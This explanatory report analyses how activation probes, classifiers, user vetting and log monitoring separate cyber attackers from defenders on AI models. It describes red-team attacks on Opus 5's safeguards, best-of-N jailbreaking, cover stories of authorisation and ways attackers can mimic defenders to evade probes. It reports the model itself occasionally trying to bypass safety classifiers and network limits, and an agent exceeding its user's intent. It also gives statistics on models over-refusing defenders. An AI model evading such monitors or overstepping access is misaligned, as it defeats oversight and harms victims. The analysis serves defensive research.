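Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at exploitation but is far ahead of Opus 4.8, which takes over after a block. The UK AI Security Institute, however, tested an earlier version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly defended company networks from the inside. In one simulated attack, Opus 5 reached the final goal in 8 of 10 attempts. The new rule therefore gives everyone nearly the full bug-finding ability of Anthropic's strongest model and relies on the classifiers to stop users from using the bugs they find in attacks.

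### Fewer blocks on Opus 5

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Some of that drop could come from allowing more kinds of request, so it doesn't show that the classifiers make 85% fewer mistakes. Suppose 60 of every 100 interventions on Fable 5 happen because someone is searching source code for bugs. Allowing those searches removes 60% of the interventions even if the classifiers are no better at recognising anything else. Either way, a developer trying to secure a product is interrupted less often.

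Anthropic checked the change on real traffic in two ways. For vulnerability searches, it sampled traffic that its linear monitoring probes had flagged and had a language model grade the requests. Opus 5's safeguards blocked far fewer of the defensive searches than Fable 5's did, and only slightly fewer searches of binaries. The sample excluded searches that the probes did not flag, so these block rates describe only flagged traffic.

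To test defensive work in general, Anthropic took cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's safeguards again blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did. This sample, too, may understate how often the safeguards block defensive work, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already blocked some security work and people who were repeatedly blocked may have taken their work elsewhere.

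Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly the same share of harmful requests as Fable 5's in a collection that Anthropic compiled itself. Anthropic shows the comparison in a chart but doesn't state the rates in the text. If the comparison is right, the company removed many blocks on defenders while missing few more attacks, at least for undisguised requests.

In the same document, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 gave harmless answers to 96.34% of harmful requests sent without any added instructions. Anthropic measured this with its real-time probes switched off, so the figure reflects the model's training alone and is not evidence about the probes. The requests covered subjects from drugs to eating disorders as well as cyber misuse.

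### Attempts to break Opus 5's safeguards

Anthropic also tested the safeguards against an adaptive attacker, a language model without refusal training that plays a human red-teamer and may call Opus 5 up to 400 times. The attacker finds out when the safeguards have blocked it and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, locking the key so that only the attacker can use it and contacting a control server. An automated check determines whether the attack worked.

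This is a much harder test than Kramár and colleagues' single rewrite of each attack. Anthropic reports a very low success rate, similar to Fable 5's. The result covers the whole set of safeguards, so it can't show how much of the resistance comes from the probe.

Three outside companies tried similar tasks under contract. People at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, but their prompts were tailored to it, and Anthropic doubts they would work on others. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and its automated attacker had not succeeded by the time Anthropic published. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker 150 times per task, also without success.

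These results support Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are hard to beat, but 150 failures don't rule out success by a patient attacker. If the attempts were independent, they would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 35 attempts. The one success came from the group that spent the most human effort, so automated attackers, though cheap to run at scale, may not be the best guide to what a skilled person could do.

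All this testing used an earlier version of Opus 5. Anthropic is confident that the results carry over because its safeguards generally work equally well across versions of a model. That assumption is fairly safe for a text classifier but worth checking for a probe, because further training changes the activations that the probe's weights were fitted to.

While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic occasionally caught the model itself trying to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a task. These cases, together with rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

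### The rules in October 2026

By October, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which it calls its most capable cyber model yet. Anthropic tells ordinary users they can review code for security, fix known issues, sort through security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code.

Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, although its July policy counted reverse engineering malware as benign. Either the policy has become stricter or accidental blocks are common enough to need a warning, and malware analysts lose time either way. To address this, Anthropic offers a verification programme that reduces blocking for approved users but by default requires them to accept human review of automated flags.

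The administrator who wants to test her patch with a working exploit may also need to apply, because her test counts as validating an exploit. The permission covers a user's own source code, but the classifiers receive only the code and what the user says about it, so an intruder who downloads an open-source file server and asks for help finding bugs in "my code" may not need to apply.

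## Whether activations can show who is attacking and who is defending

A probe can tell an intruder from an administrator only if the model's activations differ between the two. If both paste in the same patch announcement and ask for the same exploit, the activations are the same, and the probe has to treat them alike. How much this matters in practice depends on how often attackers and defenders give a model the same material, and on whether probes detect the differences when there are some.

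### The identical-input argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so its activations depend only on its inputs. These include the user's messages, the developer's instructions, uploaded files and the output of any tools the model runs.
2. An attacker and a defender can supply the same inputs.
3. A probe computes its score from the activations alone.

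A probe therefore gives an attacker and a defender the same score whenever their inputs match. Even a probe that detects exploit requests perfectly will flag both. More training data can't help, because there is no difference for the probe to learn. Given only the conversation, a text classifier, a stronger language model or a human reviewer couldn't tell them apart either.

Models usually pick each token of a response partly at random, so an attacker and a defender who send the same prompt can get different responses, and a probe that scores responses may flag only one of the two. But the random choices don't depend on who sent the prompt, so over many repetitions the probe would flag the attacker and the defender equally often.

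The second premise is the most open to dispute, since an attacker's and a defender's inputs can match but may rarely do so. A developer can also make the premise false by adding something to the input that the user can't forge, such as a verified identity.

### A limit on every classifier

Attackers' and defenders' inputs usually overlap only partly, and the amount of overlap limits how accurately any classifier can tell the two groups apart. The standard measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all possible sets of inputs, between the share of attackers' inputs in the set and the share of defenders' inputs in it. The distance is 0 if each input is equally common in both groups and 1 if the groups never send the same input.

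Suppose, for illustration, that security users only ever make three requests:

| Request | Share of attackers' requests | Share of defenders' requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Write an exploit for a published flaw | 50% | 50% |
| Scan a network | 20% | 50% |
| Write ransomware | 30% | 0% |

The largest difference is 30 percentage points, for ransomware, so the distance is 0.3. Adding exploits to the collection doesn't change the difference, and adding scans as well reduces it to zero.

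Any classifier with a threshold divides all possible inputs into those it flags and those it doesn't. The flagged inputs are one particular collection, so the gap between its detection rate (the share of attackers' inputs that it flags) and its false positive rate cannot be more than the largest difference for any collection:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Flagging some inputs at random doesn't get round the limit, because it only averages over several such divisions.

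Now suppose that 70% of attackers' requests come from the same distribution as defenders' requests, and the other 30% are of kinds that defenders never send. A classifier must flag the shared requests at the same rate for both groups, so its detection rate is at most:

0.7 × false positive rate + 0.3

For this mixture, where the distance is 0.3, no classifier can catch more than 30.7% of attackers' requests at a 1% false positive rate. To catch half of them, a classifier would have to flag at least 29% of defenders' requests.

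The limit applies to detection, and precision can still be high. In this example, an ideal classifier could flag only the distinctive 30% and no defenders, but it would miss the other 70%.

A classifier's false positive rate also depends on whom the developer counts as benign. Most people never ask for exploits, so attackers' requests resemble those of security professionals much more than they resemble ordinary traffic. A classifier can therefore flag nearly every penetration tester and still have a very low false positive rate across all users.

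The distance is at least as large as any classifier's detection rate minus its false positive rate. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected caught about 91% of short attacks and flagged about 7% of short hard negatives, so those two sets of prompts were at least 0.84 apart, ignoring sampling error. Experts labeled the prompts by reading them, so two identical prompts would normally get the same label whoever sent them. The result therefore doesn't refute the identical-input argument. Testing that argument requires labels based on information outside the prompts, such as records of which users had permission to attack which systems.

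Attackers can also make their requests more similar to defenders' requests. An attacker who learns that ransomware requests attract attention can send those to another model and send the monitored model only requests that defenders also send.

Scoring more of a user's work can make attackers and defenders easier to separate. In the 70% example, someone who sends ten independent requests will send at least one distinctive request 97% of the time. But the chance of wrongly flagging a defender at least once also rises, from 1% for one request to almost 10% for ten. And an attacker who deliberately copies defenders will do so in every request, so the ten requests would not be independent.

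### Three jobs that attackers and defenders share

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved work that security teams do every day.

One is exploit validation, which the administrator does when she tests her exploit on unpatched and patched copies of the file server. A Chinese-speaking group ran a similar test on network appliances. Its automated workflow took the appliances' software apart, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tried them on lab copies, and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. A research company that reports flaws to manufacturers might do the same. The group's members were unremarkable too, and included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The clearest evidence of an attack came from a separate workflow, in which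 the group tried to break into the same kinds of appliance at several government organisations, so a probe that scored only the lab sessions would have missed it.

A defender analysing malware may run a sample through several security products to see which ones detect it, then work out what triggers the detection. A group that Anthropic associates with Russian state espionage had AI agents do this to its own malware. The agents then rewrote whatever had triggered the detection and repeated the process until no product detected the file. The rewriting distinguishes this work from the defender's analysis, but a red team with a client's permission may also rewrite malware to test whether the client's defences would catch it. Evading antivirus software is a prohibited use on Fable 5, so flagging the rewriting would be correct under Anthropic's policy, but the flag would not establish that the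 user lacked permission.

The third job is credential testing. Companies search their own apps for passwords and access keys that programmers left in the code, and check which still work so they can replace them. An operator suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a scanning tool to search them for keys. The working keys gave the operator a way into other companies' systems. Testing a single key looks the same in both cases, but a company checking its own apps would not be testing keys that belong to thousands of unrelated companies. An academic survey of leaked keys might, though.

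One of the ShinyHunters attackers also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the same person was doing paid defensive work for the companies and committing crimes against them. Even a probe that could identify the user would not show whether a given request was for the defensive work or the crimes.

### Evidence that turns up during agentic work

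The best reply to the identical-input argument is that real attackers rarely stop at a single ambiguous request. When a model works as an agent, the output of every command becomes part of its input, so its activations can reflect whose system it is in and what it is doing there. The table lists some evidence that may appear, with examples from the attacks that Anthropic disrupted.

| Evidence | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
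|---|---|---|
| Targets | Scans of email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations | A tester's client may own many systems |
| Stolen credentials | Live tests of stolen keys, followed by grading for resale | Red teams may use passwords they find during a test |
| Data theft | More than a terabyte taken from a technology provider, then published to force a payment | Testers may copy a few records as proof of access |
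| Persistence (keeping access for later) | Altered backups that would infect the victim again when restored | Red teams may leave a temporary way back in |
| No written scope of work | Not usable as a clue against one attacker, who kept a scope file for every target | Testers may keep the contract somewhere else |

A few of these clues are close to conclusive, since it is hard to think of an authorised test that involves grading stolen keys for resale or publishing a client's data. Several weaker clues can also be strong evidence together. For example, few testers would do all of the following: scan ministries in one country, copy whole mailboxes and turn off read receipts so that the owners don't notice.

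A missing scope of work is much weaker evidence. If 10% of authorised testers pasted a scope document into the conversation and 2% of attackers pasted a fake one, a document would make the odds of authorisation five times as high. Its absence would raise the odds of an attack by only 9% (98/90 = 1.09), because most testers don't supply one either. If attackers learned that documents help, more of them would paste fakes, and the documents would lose their value as evidence.

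The strongest evidence also tends to appear late in an intrusion. Early steps, such as listing accounts or trying a password, are part of a normal penetration test too, and an attack can move past them quickly. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A probe that flags only bulk data theft will make fewer false accusations, but it will catch attackers only after they have the data.

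A probe that scores one session at a time has a better chance of connecting an exploit to its victims when the attacker keeps the work in one session. A French-speaking hacktivist developed an exploit for WordPress, software that runs websites, and built the lab for testing it in the same session. The exploit later worked on at least four victims' sites. The Chinese-speaking group, by contrast, ran its lab research and its intrusions as separate workflows.

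### How Anthropic found real attackers

The best-known case of attackers giving a model a cover story is a 2025 spying campaign that used Claude. The operators reportedly posed as security testers, so the model had a claim of authorisation in its context from the beginning. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September, and a later investigation determined that it was an espionage campaign.

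The techniques alone would not have singled these operators out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the campaign with other misuse that Anthropic had found. The operators used 30 attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and some low-risk accounts used more. The operators ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Kali Linux, an operating system made for penetration testing, and connected it to open-source testing tools. Their choice of tools was much like that of the testers they claimed to be.

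Guru and colleagues thought the campaign stood out because Claude carried out a long chain of steps by itself, from finding targets to taking data. That autonomy is a useful sign of danger, but it is weak evidence about whether the work was authorised, because companies also automate authorised tests. Several of the attacks in the September 2026 report involved PentAGI, an openly available framework for automated testing. The campaign's victims were better evidence of malice, because they included governments and critical infrastructure in several countries, and no ordinary testing contract would cover them all.

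Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, but these had the highest average risk score, 56 out of 100, compared with 47 overall. Anthropic has since expanded its probes to cover behaviour that the analysis linked to high risk.

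This should help the probes find serious intruders, but it may also make them flag penetration testers, whose job includes moving between machines. The data can't show how large that problem is, because they contain no defenders. They also leave out any attackers Anthropic didn't notice, including any whose requests looked just like a defender's, so the study mainly covers attacker traffic that investigators could already recognise.

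No public account of these cases appears to credit a probe with finding the attackers. Anthropic's full report on the 2025 campaign presents the investigation as the work of its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse. The company discovered the campaign about five months before it announced its new cyber probes for Opus 4.6. Guru and colleagues credit automated safeguards and investigators together with finding the 832 accounts, but don't say how many each found. The September 2026 report seldom explains how Anthropic learned of the cyber cases. Probes are among the company's automated safeguards, so they may well have raised some of the first alerts, but outsiders can't tell how many.

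The September report adds that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. Attackers may have avoided those models or failed to get anything useful from them, or some may have succeeded without being noticed. Fable 5 was also public for less than three of the nine months the report covers, so there was less time for misuse.

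### Whether probes notice differences in the text

Even when attackers and defenders write different things, a probe still has to detect the relevant difference. Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* on 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one that share a topic and are similar in form. In Schwarz's example, one request is to adapt a malicious program for an attack, and the other is to analyse it during an authorised investigation. The pairs cover ten categories of request, so the results are not specific to cyber misuse.

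Schwarz trained a simple probe for each of five open models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones from public datasets. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On a broad test, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. On the main set of 70 pairs, that rate fell to between 70% and 86%, depending on the model.

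The errors at the chosen threshold were much worse than that drop suggests. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a public benchmark, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed the problem.

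The probes did pick up something about what the user was asking for. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much between pairs that no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%.

That average shows whether the probes had reached the limit set by the texts. The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is:

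detection rate − false positive rate = 1 − 2 × average error

An average error of 23% to 33% means a gap of 34 to 54 percentage points. Schwarz then trained new probes for three of the models on labelled pairs, and their average error on held-out pairs was only 4% to 11%, a gap of 77 to 93 points. The texts therefore differed enough for a classifier to separate them much better than the original probes had. Those probes failed because they hadn't learned which differences mattered from 200 broadly chosen examples. Kale and Vishwanath similarly improved prompt-injection probes by using matched examples.

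Other classifiers trained on the same 200 examples made the opposite mistake, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Using a more flexible classifier did not remove the need for better training examples.

These error rates probably overstate the problem for a production probe, because Google used about 16 times as many training texts and probe designs that Schwarz did not test. His results from training on pairs may also be too good. Language models wrote the pairs, and after training on labelled pairs, a classifier that used only words and two-word phrases could rank a harmful request above a harmless one 95.5% of the time. An automated check with GPT-5.6 Sol matched 94% of the labels but rated the two requests as similar in form in only 72% of its comparisons, so some pairs were evidently less alike than Schwarz had intended.

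Schwarz labelled each request by the action it asked for, and did not test whether a probe can detect whether the sender had permission. A legitimate request would still have been labelled harmless if an intruder had sent it word for word.

*NeuroFilter* (2026), a study of probes for detecting attempts to extract private information, uses "intent" in the same narrow sense. It reports that the probes separated adversarial prompts from benign ones with high accuracy, but the activation pattern that marked a prompt as adversarial varied with what information was appropriate to share in that situation. There may therefore be no single pattern for "malicious intent", and a cyber probe might need to learn separate patterns for, say, credential theft and malware development. Even then, it would detect only what the prompt is meant to obtain.

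No published study appears to have tested a cyber probe on requests labeled by whether the user had verified permission. Such a test could compare sessions from professional security testers with sessions from confirmed intruders, matched for task and tools. Developers that vet users and keep records of banned accounts may already have much of the data.

### What activations add to the model's own answer

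A model can also process information that never appears in its output. In principle, a probe could detect signs of an intrusion in the activations while the model continues the task as if the user's cover story were true. This would make probes more useful than the model's written judgement, even though both are limited to the facts in the input.

The best evidence for this from security work concerns insecure code. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained linear probes on vulnerable Python functions paired with their repaired versions. The pairs covered four types of flaw. Wiryadi then tested the probes on real vulnerabilities of other types, using five open models.

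For 147 vulnerabilities that programmers had each fixed by changing a single function, the probes scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one 61% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wiryadi asked the same models whether the code was vulnerable, they wrote the same answer for both versions 72% to 97% of the time.

Part of the probes' advantage arises because a written "yes" or "no" hides small differences in the model's confidence. The probability that the model assigns to "yes" retains these differences. When Wiryadi let the models reason first and then compared these probabilities, the vulnerable version ranked higher in 45% to 58% of cases. The probes still did better on every model, but the difference was statistically significant on only one of the five.

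The result modestly supports the idea that activations can provide usable information that the written answer leaves out. A probe that ranks a pair correctly two times out of three is far from a reliable detector. The result also doesn't test whether activations reveal intent. The text of the vulnerable function differs from that of the repaired one, but there may be no such difference between the administrator's text and the intruder's.

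Developers can also make relevant information easier for a probe to use by prompting the model. *Prompted to Discriminate* recommends adding a 29-token instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message, and training the probe on the activation at the end of that instruction. The instruction runs in a side branch that reuses the computation already done for the prompt. Even an instruction with meaningless category names helped the probes rank malicious inputs above benign ones. Naming the real categories also helped them catch more malicious inputs at low false positive rates.

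Every user gets the same added instruction, so identical requests still produce identical activations. The improvement comes from better use of what the user has supplied. The study used chat-style benchmarks and did not test multi-turn conversations or records of tool use, where most evidence about targets and stolen data would appear.

### Claims of authorisation

Defenders can supply the missing fact by saying that they have permission. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, this seemed to hurt them, because models refused requests more often when the requests mentioned authorisation. The published rates correspond to only 29 refusals among 133 such requests, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

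Vocabulary had a larger effect. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they sorted the requests by keyword, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. They also highlight a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined such words with a claim of authorisation. That rate is consistent with 5 refusals out of 10 requests, too few to support much of a conclusion.

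Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Every request came from a defender in the same competition, so the differences reflect how each developer trained its model. None of the models refused any request for log analysis, which rarely requires attackers' vocabulary.

Individual words explain only part of the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained a classifier to predict refusals from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning. It ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier that used only the presence of offensive terms or a claim of authorisation. The researchers conclude that the models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, without inferring who is asking or why. These refusals came from the models' training, but a probe could similarly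 learn from its labels to flag requests that resemble harmful ones.

Some distrust of claims of authorisation is reasonable, because a claim is evidence of permission only if defenders make it more often than attackers do. If 30% of each group claim to be authorised, the claim isn't evidence either way. If attackers make it more often because they have read that it works, it is evidence that the user is an attacker, and an honest tester is better off not making it.

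A person can reword a request to leave out the claim of permission, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated defensive agent may not be able to. Its standing instructions may well say that it has permission to analyse threats, so every request it makes would include that claim. A refusal halfway through an incident could leave the system it defends exposed.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* avoids the problem by basing decisions on a request's technical substance rather than the user's stated intent. This is a consistent way to handle claims that nobody can check, but it discards any information that honest claims provide. To measure how much they provide, researchers would need to know how often attackers also claim authorisation. Campbell and colleagues' study cannot show this because every request in it came from a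 defender.

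## Adding information from outside the conversation

If two people send the same text, a developer needs evidence from outside the conversation to treat them differently. An intruder can copy an administrator's request word for word, but her passport, her employer's registration and her account's history are harder to copy.

The odds calculation for two-stage checks also works for vetting:

odds that an approved user is an attacker = odds before vetting × (share of attackers approved / share of defenders approved)

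Suppose one in five people who ask for a certain exploit is an attacker, so the odds of attacker to defender are 1 to 4. If a vetting programme approves 2% of those attackers and 60% of the defenders, the odds among approved users fall to 1 to 120, even though the classifier hasn't improved. The other 40% of defenders, who failed the vetting or never applied, still can't get the exploit.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

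Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards for users it has approved. This programme had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three, all of which include Anthropic's Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, offensive tools, exploit development | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
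| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every applicant describes their security work and goes through an identity check. Individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply a legal name, address and registration number.

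Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's own red team has to show that the company runs a serious security programme, such as by providing a recognised certificate or evidence of a paid bug bounty run for at least a year. It must also give the team's name, leader and approximate size, and show the team's skill through certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A penetration testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

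Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review for current models.

Most of this evidence shows who the applicants are and whether they are competent, not whether they have permission for a particular test. In-house and government red teams do have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the published requirements don't mention any check of individual targets.

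The security controls are meant to keep other people out of approved accounts. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it also requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds company accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

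Applicants themselves attest that these controls are in place, although Anthropic's console enforces some of them by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. The rules for the upper two tiers conflict, because the application requirements require replacing API keys weekly, while the set-up instructions require turning them off altogether.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The list isn't exhaustive and doesn't name ransomware. Under the earlier programme, Anthropic said it would block ransomware for every user, according to an email reproduced by Fintable (2026). The ban on extortion covers the usual purpose of ransomware, but it's unclear whether a red team may build a harmless imitation for a drill.

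By default, approved users must accept data retention by Anthropic and human review of automated flags. Organisations exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without data retention. Human review makes sense as a replacement for blocks, since an attacker who was approved would face fewer blocks.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work while it tries to reduce false positives. Relaxing a classifier also can't remove refusals that the model learned in training.

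### One exploit request in each tier

The administrator still wants a working exploit to test the patch on copies of her company's file server. Anthropic has not published any test of how each tier handles such a request, so the description below is based on what its rules imply.

| Her access | Expected treatment |
|---|---|
| None | Block |
| Defense Access | Help with confirming the flaw, but possibly a block on building the exploit |
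| Red Team Access | Allow, if someone with authority over the server has approved the test |
| Specialized Access | Allow, although a test of an ordinary file server doesn't need this tier |

Without access, Anthropic's default block on high-risk dual use applies to her. The outcome with Defense Access is the hardest to predict, because it covers validating vulnerabilities, which is the purpose of her test, but only Red Team Access lists exploit development. A file that crashes the server might be enough to validate the flaw, while a reliable exploit that runs commands looks more like exploit development.

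If the server belonged to a client, her firm would need separate approval for external use, even with Red Team Access. Under the arrangement for managed services, the firm's own staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

If Anthropic doesn't tell the model which tier she has, a probe gives her request the same score in all four rows, and the account record determines how the system responds.

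### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI has renamed its trusted-access programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and individuals can't currently apply for it. OpenAI lists patch validation under Blue, so the administrator's test fits that tier more clearly than it fits Anthropic's Defense Access.

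Her result would still depend on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless her workspace also has Red approval. She would need Red itself for GPT-6.2 Astra. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and varies the safeguards.

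Reduced refusals are off by default, and an approved user has to turn them on for a request. This keeps routine work under the standard safeguards, which could limit the damage if hidden instructions in a web page hijack an agent during an unrelated task.

Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone or computer for this purpose, because the user could copy or sync it. Organisations go through a separate process.

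Like Anthropic, OpenAI warns that safeguards can still apply after approval. It may block or slow a request, or send it to a fallback model, if the request looks like offensive cyber activity or is too ambiguous to complete safely. An approved user's wording therefore still matters, even though OpenAI now has some information about whether the user has permission.

### Evidence spread over many requests

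Vetting happens before users start work, so it can't show what they do once approved. To see that, a developer needs to look at the account's later activity, and especially needs a way to connect requests that look harmless individually.

Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and each session contains something three times as likely to come from an intruder as from a legitimate user. A system that discards each session after checking it never gets beyond odds of 3 to 9,999 that the account belongs to an intruder. A system that keeps eight independent sessions can multiply their likelihood ratios, which gives odds of 3^8 = 6,561 to 9,999, or a probability of about 40%. Sessions by the same user aren't independent, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

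In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring organisations that use its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The repetition is obvious to anyone who sees the variations together.

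The argument for keeping data is sound, but there is little public evidence of what the new rule has caught. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report provides none because it includes no cyber cases involving those models.

Many companies had used Claude under zero data retention, where the developer discards prompts and responses after processing them. Some, particularly those in regulated industries, couldn't accept the new rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presented a compromise on 1 September, and the company released it as a public beta on 23 November.

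### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) moves stored prompts and responses to the customer's own cloud account, encrypted under the customer's keys, and Anthropic deletes its temporary copies. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers still have to keep the data for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the data in occasional 15-minute sessions for signs of sophisticated attacks.

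When a scan finds a suspicious pattern, EFS creates a record called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the record contains details such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which also receives an alert but can't read the conversations.

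It isn't clear how the team reads the flagged transcripts. According to Anthropic documentation cited in Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), customers' own staff can't read the stored safety records directly. Investigators may need separate logs or a tool that unlocks only flagged material.

EFS adds to the checks on single requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes the kind of attack that gets past those checks, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The attack hit roughly 50 organisations. EFS also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database. Vetting users can't prevent that, because the user may be honest.

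Anthropic doesn't say whether the scans use activation probes. The stored records hold text, so a probe could score them only if the software ran the text through the model again. Storing the probe's original scores would take less compute and might work almost as well for finding accounts whose scores repeatedly come close to the threshold.

The published descriptions of EFS don't include a detection rate or false positive rate. On Anthropic's own platform, coverage is limited to requests sent through the Messages API. Exame notes that it doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents.

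An attacker could also work slowly. At one session every ten days, a 30-day window would contain about three sessions, and the probability in the earlier example would stay below 0.3%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic had neither said how long its monitoring window was nor argued that detection needs specifically 30 days.

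OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal without the underlying text. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it under keys they control. OpenAI requires the system for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use zero data retention.

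### Stolen and resold accounts

Someone who steals an approved account gets the owner's reduced safeguards. If theft and resale raised the share of attackers with approved access from 2% to 10% in the vetting example, the odds would rise from 1 in 120 to 1 in 24.

Both developers respond with stricter login rules. Replacing keys weekly helps only a little, because an intruder may need only hours, as in the ShinyHunters case. Anthropic's upcoming ban on long-lived keys and OpenAI's rule that GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses are better protections, but neither stops an intruder who controls a computer inside the approved company.

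Monitoring gives the developer another chance to catch misuse. Anthropic says misuse has involved stolen enterprise credentials and is difficult to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. For instance, a thief might scan unfamiliar networks with a key that its owner had used only to review code. Monitoring is less useful when the key belongs to a penetration testing firm that scans unfamiliar networks every week.

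Resale is harder to prevent with login rules because the account's owner cooperates. OpenAI bans resale and any use of Daybreak by third parties. Anthropic can remove an organisation that serves customers without approval, and it doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. That restriction also shuts out legitimate security companies, but without it, customers whom Anthropic has never vetted could use the model to develop exploits.

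### Insiders and work beyond the permission

Some attackers would pass an identity check without lying. The ShinyHunters attacker who also claimed to collect bug bounties might be one, since Defense Access is open to bug bounty hunters. Verifying such a person's name might deter them and would help investigators after an attack, but it wouldn't make their next request easier to classify.

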